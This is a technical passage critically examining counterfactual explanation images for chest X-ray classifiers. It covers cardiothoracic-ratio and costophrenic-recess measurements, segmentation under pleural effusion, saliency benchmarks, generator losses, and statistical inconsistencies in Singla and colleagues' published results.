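The score does not measure how much fluid there is. The detector learned from two classes, healthy and blunt, with no labels for whether a blunt corner held 200 ml or a litre, so two effusions of very different volumes could both score 0.1. CT is the usual way to measure the volume, but there are rougher measures for X-rays. *CheXpercept* (2026), a set of test questions for AI models, includes a question on the proportion of the lung area the effusion occupies, while *RadAgents* (2025) compares the height of the fluid with that of the lung.

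The score doesn't measure an angle, because the detector can use anything in and around the box that separates the two classes. The phrases used to define the classes probably introduce many such differences. "Lungs are clear" describes the lungs as a whole and doesn't mention the corner. Patients whose reports contain that phrase are likely to be healthier in general than patients with blunting, who may also have hazy lungs, tubes or an AP film. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognise a dark, clear lung base. If an explainer made the lung base darker and left the corner blunt, the score could still rise.

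A low score is also ambiguous. The recess may be blunt, or the detector may have failed to recognise a recess, for example because the explainer smudged that part of the image. Singla and colleagues describe separate detectors for healthy and blunt recesses, which could tell these cases apart because a smudge should get low confidence from both. But in their example images, the score for a blunt recess is one minus the score for a healthy one, so a smudged corner would look like strong evidence of blunting.

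The recess score's calibration is unknown, although it looks like a probability. Real X-rays that the classifier scored below 0.2 for effusion had an average recess score of 0.69, and those it scored above 0.8 had an average of 0.42. If nearly everyone in the first group had healthy recesses, a calibrated score should have averaged close to 1. The detector may also be inaccurate because it was trained on so few images. A related detector for pacemakers and other hardware, also trained on 300 boxed X-rays per object, had an accuracy of 80%. The recess score moved in the expected direction in the counterfactual images, but a change of 0.1 has no fixed clinical meaning, so it seems best to compare it with the gap of 0.27 between the two real groups.

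Every frontal X-ray also shows two recesses. An effusion on one side leaves the other corner sharp, so taking the higher of the two scores would miss it, and averaging them would halve the change. Any study that uses the score should state which side it measured or how it combined the two sides.

The most serious limitation is probably that the classifier and the recess detector were both trained on labels drawn from the text of MIMIC-CXR reports. Radiologists often write "blunting of the costophrenic angle" as evidence of a small effusion, so the two sets of labels also overlap in meaning. If effusion and blunting are both more common on AP films, for instance, both networks could learn to respond to the general appearance of AP films. An explainer that changed this appearance would then move the classifier score and the recess score together, even if the recess itself did not change.

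A radiologist could check for this by grading a sample of original and altered corners as sharp or blunt, without seeing either score. The sample should include corners blunted by scarring in otherwise clear lungs. If the detector gives these a high score, it is responding to the clear lung rather than the shape of the corner.

### When fluid hides the edge of the lung

The lung mask needed for the cardiothoracic ratio is unreliable for measuring the shape of the recess when there is an effusion. Fluid and the diaphragm are both pale, so the clearest edge is between the fluid and the dark, air-filled lung. A segmentation network tends to follow that edge. When it does, the mask stops at the top of the fluid and leaves out the part of the lung behind it.

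This makes the 2013 method fail in patients with pleural fluid, for whom the measurement matters most. The fluid rises slightly at the chest wall, so the lowest pixel of the mask may lie well away from the wall, at the bottom of the meniscus. The software would treat that pixel as the tip of the recess and measure an angle between edges that aren't part of the recess.

The error can also affect the cardiothoracic ratio, because the chest width is measured between the outermost points of the lungs. Suppose the heart is 100 pixels wide and the chest 200, giving a ratio of 0.50. If fluid hides the outer eight pixels of one lung at its widest point, the measured chest width falls to 192 and the ratio rises to 0.52. A counterfactual image without the fluid would return the ratio to 0.50, and the heart would seem to have shrunk.

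In *CF-Seg*, Mehta, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse segmentation becomes when a patient has pleural effusion. They tested CheXMask, a public collection of masks that a neural network drew for the X-rays in two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. Radiologists outlined the lungs by hand in 50 X-rays with effusion and 20 without from each dataset. The researchers compared these outlines with CheXMask's using the Dice score, which is twice the area where two masks overlap divided by the sum of their areas, so identical masks score 1. CheXMask scored above 0.95 for healthy patients and about 0.87 for patients with effusion, whose lung masks were too small, especially on the right. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the effect of fluid is easier to see on the right because the heart already covers more of the left lung.

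They solve this by removing the effusion from the image before segmenting it. They use a generative network with a causal model, which represents how the image depends on variables such as the patient's sex and disease. The network first infers the features of the X-ray that these variables don't account for, such as the individual shape of the chest. It then sets the disease variable to "no finding" and regenerates the X-ray with everything else held fixed. An ordinary U-Net, which needs no retraining, outlines the lungs in this disease-free copy, and the outline serves as the mask for the original.

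Two radiologists, one for each collection, compared CF-Seg's masks with CheXMask's on 300 X-rays each, without knowing which mask was which. They preferred CF-Seg's for more than 70% of the images with effusion, but slightly preferred CheXMask's for healthy patients.

The Dice scores against the hand-drawn outlines improved less than this suggests. Mehta and colleagues report them for all 50 effusion images in each collection, and separately for the images in which the radiologist drew larger lungs than CheXMask had. For both lungs together, as percentages, they were:

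| Collection | U-Net, all images | CF-Seg, all images | U-Net, lungs drawn too small | CF-Seg, lungs drawn too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 90.30 | 91.05 | 87.45 | 90.03 |
| PadChest | 90.52 | 91.20 | 87.87 | 90.31 |

CF-Seg's gain is less than one point overall and about two and a half points on images where CheXMask drew the lungs too small. Selecting those images favours CF-Seg, because any method that draws larger lungs would tend to do better on them. There were more than 35 such images in each set of 50. If there were 36, the averages imply that CF-Seg lost about four points on the other 14. It seems to correct a real error in most patients with effusion while introducing fewer new ones.

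Mehta and colleagues also ran CF-Seg on their full test sets, which have no hand-drawn outlines. Its right-lung sizes for patients with and without effusion overlapped much more than those from the U-Net alone. They take this as a sign that CF-Seg recovers the true anatomy, assuming that the two groups have lungs of similar size. This is weaker evidence, because a generator that made every lung look average would produce the same overlap.

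CF-Seg could help to measure chest width in patients who have both an enlarged heart and an effusion, but it can't help to score the recess. Researchers would have to apply it to both the original X-ray and the counterfactual image, and removing the effusion from both would also remove the difference in the recess that they wanted to measure.

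## Producing explanation images that can be measured

A saliency map has no cardiothoracic ratio (CTR) of its own, because it colours regions of the patient's X-ray without changing the width of the heart or chest. Measuring the coloured patch instead doesn't help much, because its width depends on the colour threshold chosen and the maps are coarse. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, produced maps of only 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 256 pixels wide, each cell would cover about 18 pixels, three times the six-pixel narrowing of the heart that took the ratio from 0.53 to 0.50 in the earlier example.

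The recess score has the same problem. Both markers can only be measured on an explanation that is itself an X-ray, while a heat map can only be scored for its location.

### Scoring heat maps by location

Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on 668 X-rays from CheXpert. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and three others outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. The researchers used two scores. Intersection over union is the area shared by the map and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's strongest pixel falls inside the outline. A hit is much easier to get than a high intersection over union. In one example with pleural effusion, the map scored a hit with an intersection over union of only 0.078.

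Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it scored significantly lower than the radiologists on overlap for five of the ten findings and on hit rate for seven. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) reused this benchmark in *Beyond Diagnosis* and reported average hit rates of 59.9% for the maps and 80.1% for the radiologists across nine findings.

Cardiomegaly is comparatively easy to locate, since the heart is a single large shape in a predictable place. The radiologists' overlap with the reference was 0.720, their best for any finding, and their hit rate was above 0.9. Effusions are often thin and curved, and can occur on both sides. The maps did worse on small, elongated or irregular regions, and often merged separate areas into one. For effusion, the maps also tended to overlap less with the reference when the classifier was less confident (a rank correlation of 0.69 between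 overlap and confidence).

A low location score may mean that the classifier relied on the wrong region, or that it used the right region but the saliency method showed it incorrectly. Saporta and colleagues consider it difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell from the score which of these happened.

A high score can be just as uninformative. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8 by 8 grid over each X-ray, told general-purpose AI models which finding was present, and asked for the cell that best represented it. GPT-4 chose a cell on the enlarged heart 89.1% of the time, but its choices were consistently near the centre of the image. GPT-5's choices varied more, and 72.0% of them were on the heart. Choosing a cell on the heart is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the heart's size.

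The results of Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* need the same caution. They trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and its Grad-CAM maps hit 96.4% of the enlarged hearts there. Across 520 findings from CheXpert, the hit rate was 57.5%, against 88.8% for radiologists. The NIH reference boxes are also a weakness because, according to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the label taken from the report.

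Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether sensible-looking maps accompany correct decisions. For each map, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. They measured how well this ratio separated true positives from false positives. The AUC was 0.484 on the NIH X-rays and 0.487 on CheXpert, no better than guessing. It reached 0.618 on X-rays from Hanoi, but the classifier's own margin above its decision threshold did better, at 0.685.

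*MedicalPatchNet* avoids part of the problem by building the explanation into the classifier, which scores patches of the X-ray. Its average AUC over the ten CheXpert findings was 0.907, almost the same as a conventional network's 0.908. Its maps should be more faithful than ones calculated afterwards, but they still show where a finding is without measuring its width.

### How the explainer redraws an X-ray

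Singla and colleagues built an explainer whose output is another X-ray. It takes the patient's X-ray *x* and a desired classifier score *c*, and returns an altered image *y*:

y = G(E(x), c)

The encoder E reduces the X-ray to a set of features in five steps, and the generator G turns these back into an image in five more. For a patient with cardiomegaly, lowering the desired score towards 0 should produce an image of the same chest with a heart that the classifier labels normal. Intermediate scores give a series of gradually changing images.

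Singla and colleagues trained separate explainers for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and edema (fluid in the lung tissue). All three explain the same DenseNet-121 classifier, whose weights stay fixed during this training. Although the paper's title describes the method as "black-box", training needs the gradient of the classifier's score, so the method doesn't suit a classifier that returns only scores.

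The dial has ten settings, each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. For each setting, the researchers sampled 2,500 to 3,000 X-rays that the classifier had not trained on. More settings would have made the series smoother, but each training batch needed a balanced mix of all of them, and ten was the most that fitted in the graphics card's memory. Larger images would have meant smaller batches and fewer settings, so the researchers kept the output to 256 pixels wide.

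Three losses guide the training. A loss is a number that the training tries to reduce, and in the version that the researchers used for comparisons they combined them as follows:

total loss = adversarial loss + classifier-consistency loss + ½ × reconstruction loss

**Adversarial loss.** This loss makes the output look like a real X-ray. The explainer is a conditional GAN, in which the generator competes with a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator sees an image with a dial setting and estimates the probability that the image is a real X-ray belonging to that setting. The loss is

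average of log D(x, c) + average of log(1 − D(y, c))

The discriminator learns to increase this sum by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The encoder and generator learn to reduce it by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

**Classifier-consistency loss.** A realistic image is no use as an explanation if the classifier gives it the wrong score, so this loss brings in the classifier *f* itself:

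r(c | y) + KL(f(y) ‖ c)

The first term comes from the discriminator and rates how well the image fits the dial setting. It adds up one learned quantity for each lower setting. Neighbouring settings therefore share most of the sum, which should help the images change gradually. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. For a yes-or-no finding it is

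KL(f ‖ c) = f log(f / c) + (1 − f) log((1 − f) / (1 − c))

If the desired score is 0.9 and the classifier gives the image 0.5, the penalty is 0.51. At a score of 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.04.

**Reconstruction loss.** This loss is meant to keep the image recognisable as the same patient. It compares the original *x* with a rebuilt copy *x′*:

sum over regions of (total pixel difference in the region / number of pixels in the region) + KL(O(x) ‖ O(x′))

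The regions come from a U-Net that marks the heart, the lungs and the background. Dividing each region's error by its number of pixels stops the largest region from dominating the penalty. If the heart covers 6,000 pixels and the background 40,000, an error in one heart pixel counts almost seven times as much as the same error in a background pixel. O is an object detector for pacemakers and other hardware. For each box it found in the original, it gives the probability that the box contains a device, and the penalty rises if the device fades from the copy.

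The explainer has to reconstruct each X-ray in two ways. When the target score is the one the X-ray already has, the explainer should return the same image. When it has altered the X-ray to match a different score, setting the target back to the original score should undo the change. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the errors in the two reconstructions.

A counterfactual image should differ from the original as little as possible, but none of the losses compares the two directly. The training encourages small changes only indirectly, by requiring that the explainer can reverse them. If the explainer darkened the whole X-ray while shrinking the heart, and could reverse both changes, the reconstruction loss would not penalize the darkening, and the other two losses might not either.

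### Checks before measuring

An altered X-ray is worth measuring only if it changes the classifier's decision, still looks like an X-ray, and keeps the patient's other features. Singla and colleagues checked all three conditions and compared their explainer with two other generators.

CycleGAN learns to translate between two sets of images. Its training set was 2,000 X-rays that the classifier scored above 0.9 and 2,000 that it scored below 0.1. The classifier had no other part in the training. xGEM uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a code and redraws them from it. xGEM searches for a code that produces an image close to the original but that the classifier labels differently.

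| Check | The Singla explainer | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flips, cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Decision flips, pleural effusion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| FID for cardiomegaly, from negative / positive originals | 4.3 / 2.4 | 12.5 / 5.6 | 1 / 1 |
| FID for pleural effusion, from negative / positive originals | 3.7 / 3.4 | 9.2 / 10.1 | 1 / 1 |

The first two rows give the share of images for which the classifier's score moved by more than 0.8. This is stricter than requiring the score to cross the midpoint, since an X-ray that starts at 0.1 has to end above 0.9.

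The explainer seems to flip more decisions than CycleGAN mainly because its training includes the classifier. When Singla and colleagues removed the Kullback–Leibler term, the share of flipped decisions fell to 0.43 for both findings, about the same as CycleGAN's. But that term rewards any change that moves the classifier's score. The change could be a narrower heart or, unless the discriminator learned to detect it, a faint pattern that no radiologist would notice. The flip rate shows that the explainer found something the classifier responds to, but it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

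For the marker measurements, the researchers kept only the altered images whose score ended above 0.8 or below 0.2, as intended, so the results describe the patients for whom the explainer worked. The 9% of cardiomegaly images that failed the flip test may not be a random sample. They could include patients whose scores depend on something the explainer can't easily redraw.

An explainer that flips the classifier's decision on one finding can also flip its decision on another. Cardiomegaly and effusion often occur together, and Singla and colleagues counted how often each explainer changed the classifier's decision on the other findings. Fluid can make the chest measure too narrow, so an explainer for cardiomegaly could lower the cardiothoracic ratio just by removing an effusion from the image.

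The third and fourth rows of the table give the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of realism. A network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the real and generated groups by the averages (μ) and covariances (Σ) of those features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The table gives values as multiples of CycleGAN's, and lower is better. The explainer scores clearly better than xGEM, whose type of autoencoder tends to produce blur that can shift the measured heart border.

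CycleGAN's low FID is weaker evidence of image quality than it seems. FID here compares original X-rays with copies altered to show the opposite diagnosis, so correctly enlarging every heart would also raise it. A generator that hardly changes the images gets an excellent score, and CycleGAN sometimes hardly changed them. FID also describes whole groups of images, so it can't show whether the heart border is sharp in a particular patient's X-ray.

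The check on devices had the weakest results. When the detector found a pacemaker in an X-ray, it also found one in the altered copy only 52% of the time. For other hardware, the figure was 63%. With an ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss in place of the special reconstruction loss, these figures were lower, at 40% and 32%. The special loss also produced images closer to the originals, as measured by a separate network's features, in 79% of cases with pacemakers and 87% with other hardware.

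The explainer apparently removed about half of the pacemakers along with its other changes. That may not matter much for this classifier, because painting out the pacemaker had changed its cardiomegaly score by only 0.03 on average. With a classifier that does use pacemakers, the explainer could change both the heart and the device in the same image, and a measured fall in the ratio would be little help in telling which change flipped the decision.

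The true preservation rate is uncertain. The detector is 80% accurate, so it may have missed some pacemakers that were still visible. It may also have accepted poor copies, because the explainer was trained against the same detector.

### Does the explainer train on its own test?

The U-Net that measures the cardiothoracic ratio also supplies the regions for the reconstruction loss. The evaluation may therefore be circular, because if the explainer were rewarded for producing hearts that the U-Net measures as narrow, it would score well when the same U-Net measured them.

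The formula contains no such reward. During training, the segmenter marks only the original X-ray, never the altered image, and its masks act as fixed weights on the pixel errors. No term in the loss measures heart width, so the explainer can't learn from this loss what the segmenter will mark as a narrow heart.

The segmenter still has some indirect influence on the altered image. When the explainer alters an X-ray and then undoes the change, the error depends on the segmenter's regions and passes back through the altered image. That image must retain enough information to rebuild the original heart, which the explainer could achieve by leaving faint traces of the old border. Those traces could affect the segmenter's later measurement. The weights also change abruptly at the heart border, where the measurement is taken, so an error in the mask could affect both training and testing. These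 effects are probably small, but repeating the measurements with a second segmenter trained on different data would be an easy way to check.

The device detector presents a more direct conflict. The explainer is trained using the detector's output for the rebuilt copies, and the same detector is then used to check whether a pacemaker has survived in the altered image. The 52% may therefore be too favourable, though the training loss applied to the rebuilt copies and not to the altered images.

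Even the recess detector, which Singla and colleagues kept out of the training, has some connection to it. The recess detector has the same design as the device detector, and both build on a network trained on MIMIC-CXR. A pattern that caused errors in one could conceivably cause errors in the other.

A generator can also be trained directly to produce a chosen heart width. Measuring the width in its output can then show how accurately the generator reaches that width, but it is not evidence that the classifier uses heart width.

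### What other generators hold fixed

Other methods of making counterfactual images differ in what they keep from the original and in whether the classifier guides the change. Both differences affect what a measurement can show.

Latent Shift is the simplest. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Gifsplanation via latent shift*. It uses an autoencoder, an encoder E and decoder G that have learned to compress and redraw X-rays without any contact with the classifier. The method encodes the patient's X-ray as z = E(x), calculates how the classifier's score on the decoded image would change with each number in the code, and moves the code in that direction:

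y = G(z + λ · ∂f(G(z)) / ∂z)

A negative λ lowers the score, a positive one raises it, and the size of λ sets how much the image changes. The autoencoder and the direction of the shift stay fixed for each patient, so the same autoencoder can explain many classifiers. The autoencoder is also not trained to produce patterns that suit any one classifier, although the shift still follows the classifier's gradient. However, nothing explicitly protects devices or the shape of the ribs, so the decoder keeps them only if the code happens to store them separately from the features that change.

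Latent Shift passes every image through the decoder, including the one with λ = 0. If the decoder's blur makes the measured heart width too small, it will probably do so at every λ, so comparing the altered image with the λ = 0 copy instead of the original X-ray should remove most of this error. The same comparison is possible with the Singla explainer, which can rebuild an X-ray at its existing score, but the published measurements compare altered images with real ones.

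StyleGAN is a GAN that controls the image through many separate style values, some affecting the broad layout and others the fine texture. An explainer can change one value at a time, hold the rest fixed, and record how the classifier's score responds. In the best case, one value changes only the width of the heart and another only the brightness of the lungs, which would help separate their effects. But style values don't necessarily match anatomical features, so the explainer would still need to measure what each one changes. Explaining a real patient's X-ray also requires finding style values that reproduce it. The match is usually imperfect, and small details such as wires are easily lost.

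Many newer generators, including those of 2025 and 2026, are diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To alter an X-ray, it adds some noise and then removes it step by step, guided by a classifier, a label or a text prompt. If it adds too little noise, the heart border may be unable to move far enough to flip the classifier's decision, and if it adds too much, the image may show a different patient. A flow model learns a continuous path between noise and images. It can follow this path backwards from the patient's X-ray to a noise pattern, then forwards again from the same pattern under a different condition. This can preserve a lot of individual detail, provided the noise pattern doesn't also encode the disease.

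Sharper images make the markers easier to measure, but sharpness doesn't ensure that the classifier guided the changes. A generator guided only by a changed disease label or prompt shows how the disease tends to look in its training data. CF-Seg, which removes effusions before segmentation, uses a label in this way. Such an image may leave the classifier's decision unchanged, as CycleGAN's often did. Even when the decision flips, a smaller heart in the image may come from what the generator learned about the label and not from the classifier.

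Some diffusion methods also use a mask and copy the original pixels back outside it. This preserves pacemakers and the rest of the anatomy very well, but it can predetermine the measurement. If the mask covers only the bases of the lungs, most of the heart border can't move, so the cardiothoracic ratio would stay almost unchanged whatever image features the classifier had used.

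## Comparing the measurements before and after the decision flips

Singla and colleagues tested whether a marker changes along with the classifier's decision. For each finding, they selected real X-rays that scored below 0.2 (negative) or above 0.8 (positive). The explainer then redrew each image, with a desired score of 1 for the negatives and 0 for the positives. The researchers measured the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR) for cardiomegaly and the recess score for pleural effusion, both before and after the redrawing.

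### Comparing each X-ray with its own copy

Heart and chest widths vary a lot between people, but subtracting each patient's original measurement from the counterfactual's removes most of that variation. Suppose three patients have ratios of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.53, and their counterfactuals have ratios of 0.45, 0.51 and 0.55. The two sets overlap heavily, but every patient's ratio rose, by 0.03 on average.

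A paired t-test compares the average difference with the amount that chance could produce:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of pairs. In the example, s is 0.01, so t is 0.03 / (0.01 / √3), or about 5.2. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the true average change were zero.

The degrees of freedom in the paper's supplement imply that 305 pairs started negative for cardiomegaly and 514 started positive. For effusion, they imply 218 and 217. Singla and colleagues had 20,000 test images for each finding, and they don't explain why the two cardiomegaly groups differ so much in size. Part of the reason may be that they excluded images that failed to flip, which they mention only in the supplement. If both cardiomegaly groups started at the same size, at least 40% of the negatives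 dropped out at some point.

In the supplement, Singla and colleagues describe the mean difference as the average causal effect on the marker of altering the image. That seems fair, apart from any error the generator introduces. But a figure caption describes it as the effect of the marker on the classification task. The design doesn't measure that, because nobody set the width of the heart and recorded how the score changed.

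### How far the markers moved

The table gives the group averages from the supplement. The last column is a rough calculation from the printed means and standard deviations, and does not appear in the paper.

| Marker and change of decision | Pairs | Real X-rays | Counterfactuals | Standard deviation of the change | Estimated share moving the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, negative to positive | 305 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 33% |
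| CTR, positive to negative | 514 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Recess score, negative to positive | 218 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 28% |
| Recess score, positive to negative | 217 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 24% |

All four averages moved in the direction a clinician would expect, and every p-value was below 0.0001.

The gap between the averages for real positive and real negative X-rays is 0.10 for the CTR and 0.27 for the recess score. When the explainer turned positives into negatives, the CTR fell by 0.14, ending below the average for real negatives. When it turned negatives into positives, the CTR rose by 0.03, about a third of the gap. (The group averages suggest 0.04, but the printed mean change is 0.03, presumably because of rounding.) The recess score changed by about half of its gap when the explainer added an effusion, and by about 70% when it removed one.

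Singla and colleagues conclude from the unequal CTR changes that a small change can turn a negative decision positive, while a large change is needed for the reverse. This may be right, but real X-rays that the classifier scores as negative have an average CTR of 0.46, so it isn't clear why a positive X-ray should have to fall to 0.42.

The images that the explainer pushed towards cardiomegaly have an average cardiothoracic ratio of 0.50, the usual clinical limit. If the ratios are spread evenly around that average, about half of these images would count as normal by the 0.5 rule, although the classifier scores them above 0.8. This isn't necessarily a fault in the explainer, because the labels themselves often disagree with the rule. But it is too strong to say that a typical image in this group shows an enlarged heart.

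### What the small p-values hide

A p-value below 0.0001 makes it very unlikely that the average change is due to chance. It doesn't show that the change is large or that most patients share it.

With a standard deviation of 0.07 and 305 pairs, an average change of 0.016, or about three pixels of heart width in a chest 200 pixels wide, would give p < 0.0001. With 3,000 pairs, an average change of one pixel would be enough to reach the same p-value. A slight blur at the heart border could shift the measurement by that much, and a t-test can't distinguish blur from a wider heart.

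The standard deviations are more informative. For X-rays that went from negative to positive for cardiomegaly, the measured ratio rose by 0.03 on average, which is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the ratio fell in about 33% of these patients even though the classifier's decision changed to cardiomegaly. Under the same assumption, the measurement changed in the opposite direction to the average in 12% of images that went from positive to negative, and in 28% and 24% of images in the two recess comparisons.

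These shares depend on the assumption of a normal distribution. If a few hearts grew a lot and the rest hardly changed, the true shares could be quite different. Anyone with the individual measurements could calculate the shares directly, without this assumption.

Some of the wrong-way changes must be measurement error. In the 2021 preprint of the study, Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their CTR pipeline "suffers from inaccuracies" and that the recess detector underperforms. They partly attribute the wide spread of the differences to these problems. They had no hand-drawn outlines for MIMIC-CXR, so they trained the segmenter on 385 X-rays from two other collections.

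The CTR results can be roughly corrected for measurement error. With the error that Gupte and colleagues reported for real X-rays, the difference between two independent measurements would have a standard deviation of about 0.044. Removing this error from the observed standard deviation of 0.07 leaves about 0.054 for real variation between patients. The wrong-way share falls only from 33% to 29%, so error of that size explains few of the wrong-way changes. The segmenter may be much less accurate on generated images. More of the wrong-way changes would then be spurious, but some of the right-way changes might be too.

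### Generated images against real ones with the same decision

Among images that the classifier scores alike, hearts measure narrower on average in generated images than in real ones. Real X-rays scored positive for cardiomegaly have an average CTR of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for counterfactuals scored positive. For negatives, the averages are 0.46 and 0.42.

The asymmetry may arise because generated images measure about 0.05 too low regardless of the desired score. Adding 0.05 back would put the counterfactual averages at 0.55 and 0.47, almost the same as those of the real groups. The two changes would become roughly +0.09 and −0.09, and the asymmetry would disappear. If so, the explainer did better than the published figures suggest. However, an error of 0.05 is ten pixels of heart width, which seems a lot for blur alone. The chest may also have become wider in the redrawn images.

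The recess scores follow a different and more worrying pattern. Counterfactuals scored negative for effusion have corners that look less healthy than those of real negatives (0.61 against 0.69), and counterfactuals scored positive have corners that look healthier than those of real positives (0.56 against 0.42). The two counterfactual groups are therefore only 0.05 apart, compared with 0.27 for the real groups.

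A drift in recess scores towards the middle can produce the expected result without any useful change to the recess. If the generator smudged every corner so that the detector gave every image a score of 0.585, whatever the desired score, the recess score would fall by 0.105 in the group that started negative and rise by 0.165 in the group that started positive. Both paired t-tests would still be highly significant. The published changes are 0.13 and 0.19, so smudging could account for more than 80% of each.

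The 0.05 difference between the two counterfactual groups is in the right direction and harder to attribute to a smudge. Judging by the widths of the paper's unpaired intervals, it is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The explainer may deserve a little more credit than that, because the two groups consist of different patients, and any original blunting or sharpness that survives in the redrawn images would narrow the gap.

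The CTR result is much more robust to this objection. Patients who started with narrower hearts than the others ended up with wider ones, by 0.08 in CTR, and a drift to the middle couldn't reverse the order.

Singla and colleagues also ran unpaired t-tests between real and counterfactual negatives, and between real and counterfactual positives. Each test compares two groups with the same decision, so a perfect explainer would produce no difference. All the p-values were again below 0.0001, which shows that the counterfactuals don't match the real X-rays they are supposed to resemble. Singla and colleagues instead cite these p-values as evidence that the markers separate normal from abnormal X-rays.

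The missing control is a copy of each X-ray rebuilt at its original score.

### Inconsistencies in the printed results

Some figures in the supplement are inconsistent with each other. The next table compares the printed intervals and t-values with those calculated from the printed means, standard deviations and numbers of pairs. Differences are real minus counterfactual, so they are negative when the measurement is higher in the counterfactual.

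| Marker and change of decision | Mean difference | 95% interval, printed | 95% interval, recalculated | t, printed | t, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, negative to positive | −0.03 | −0.03 to −0.01 | −0.04 to −0.02 | −4.4 | −7.5 |
| CTR, positive to negative | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 24.7 | 26.5 |
| Recess score, negative to positive | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
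| Recess score, positive to negative | −0.19 | −0.18 to −0.09 | −0.23 to −0.15 | −6.7 | −10.4 |

The clearest error is in the last row, where the mean of −0.19 lies outside its interval. A mean difference should be at the centre of an interval of this kind. Rounding can explain the small discrepancy for CTR in the second row, but not the other three t-values, which are all too small.

In the three problem rows, the printed intervals and t-values agree fairly well with each other and suggest mean differences of about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.13. The printed means are 0.03, 0.13 and 0.19, which agree with the group averages. The table may combine results from two versions of the analysis. If the smaller differences are correct, the estimated shares of images moving the wrong way rise to about 39%, 33% and 31%.

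The unpaired recess results have a similar problem. The averages for real and counterfactual negatives differ by 0.08, but the printed interval runs from 0.18 to 0.27. For positives, the difference is −0.14, but the interval runs from −0.32 to −0.21. If these intervals were right, the counterfactual negatives would average about 0.47 and the counterfactual positives about 0.69, so the recess would look worse after an effusion was removed than after one was added. That contradicts the paired results, and mislabelled rows seem a more likely cause. One row of the paired results is mislabelled as showing counterfactuals that go from positive to positive.

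None of this changes the direction of the paired results, and even the smaller t-values are highly significant. The sizes of the differences are less certain, particularly for the recess score.

### Ratios in the example images

The supplement also shows X-rays of four patients with their measured ratios, which are odd. Each patient has an original X-ray and two redrawn ones, one at the normal end of the scale and one at the abnormal end.

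| Classifier's decision on the original | CTR, original | CTR, redrawn as normal | CTR, redrawn as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Positive | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Positive | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Both patients with a negative decision have ratios far below the averages for normal hearts in the large Bangkok study (0.455) and for negatives in this study (0.46). Both patients with a positive decision also have ratios far below their group's average of 0.56, and below the clinical limit of 0.5. Four examples can be unrepresentative, but it would be surprising for all four to be this low by chance. The segmenter may have marked too little of the heart in these images, or the ratios in the figure may have been calculated differently from those in the table.

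In the first patient, the ratio is the same in the original and abnormal images, so the decision changed even though the marker did not. Singla and colleagues present the two negative patients as examples of how small a change in the ratio can be enough to change the decision, but the first patient's decision could just as well have changed for some other reason.

Comparing the two redrawn images of each patient is fairer, because both have been through the generator and share its errors. Their measurements differ by 0.05, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.11, all in the expected direction. The paper doesn't report averages for this comparison, though calculating them would require no new images.

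The 2021 preprint shows several steps for one patient. As the cardiomegaly score rose from 0.04 to 0.17, 0.76 and 0.98, the ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.30 and 0.34. The two increase together at every step, which is more convincing than a single before-and-after pair. But the score reached 0.98 at a ratio of 0.34, well below the clinical limit. Either the measurement is badly off or the classifier's decision doesn't depend on anything like that limit.

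### When other findings flip too

Altering an image to remove cardiomegaly may also remove pleural effusion or edema, so a change in the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR) may be partly due to the loss of the other finding.

Singla and colleagues report these off-target flips in a grid. Each row is an explainer for one target finding, each column is a finding that the classifier scores, and each cell gives the share of counterfactuals for which the classifier's decision on that finding differs from its decision on the original image. Where the row and column are the same finding, the cell gives the explainer's ordinary flip rate, which is 0.98 for edema. A selective explainer would have high values in those cells and low values in the rest.

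It may be unreasonable to expect low values everywhere else, because heart failure can cause an enlarged heart, pleural effusion and edema in the same patient. A realistic picture of a patient without cardiomegaly might well show less fluid too. But reproducing such combinations more faithfully makes it harder to tell which part of the change the classifier responded to.

An edema example in the preprint shows that the markers can also change in explanations of other diagnoses, so a rise in the CTR isn't specific to explanations of cardiomegaly. As the edema score rose from 0.19 to 0.41 and then 0.71, the CTR rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and then 0.55, before slipping to 0.52 when the score reached 0.97. The overall rise of 0.11 was more than three times the average rise when the explainer added cardiomegaly. The recess also became blurred. Singla and colleagues regard both changes as consistent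 with edema caused by heart disease, which is medically reasonable.

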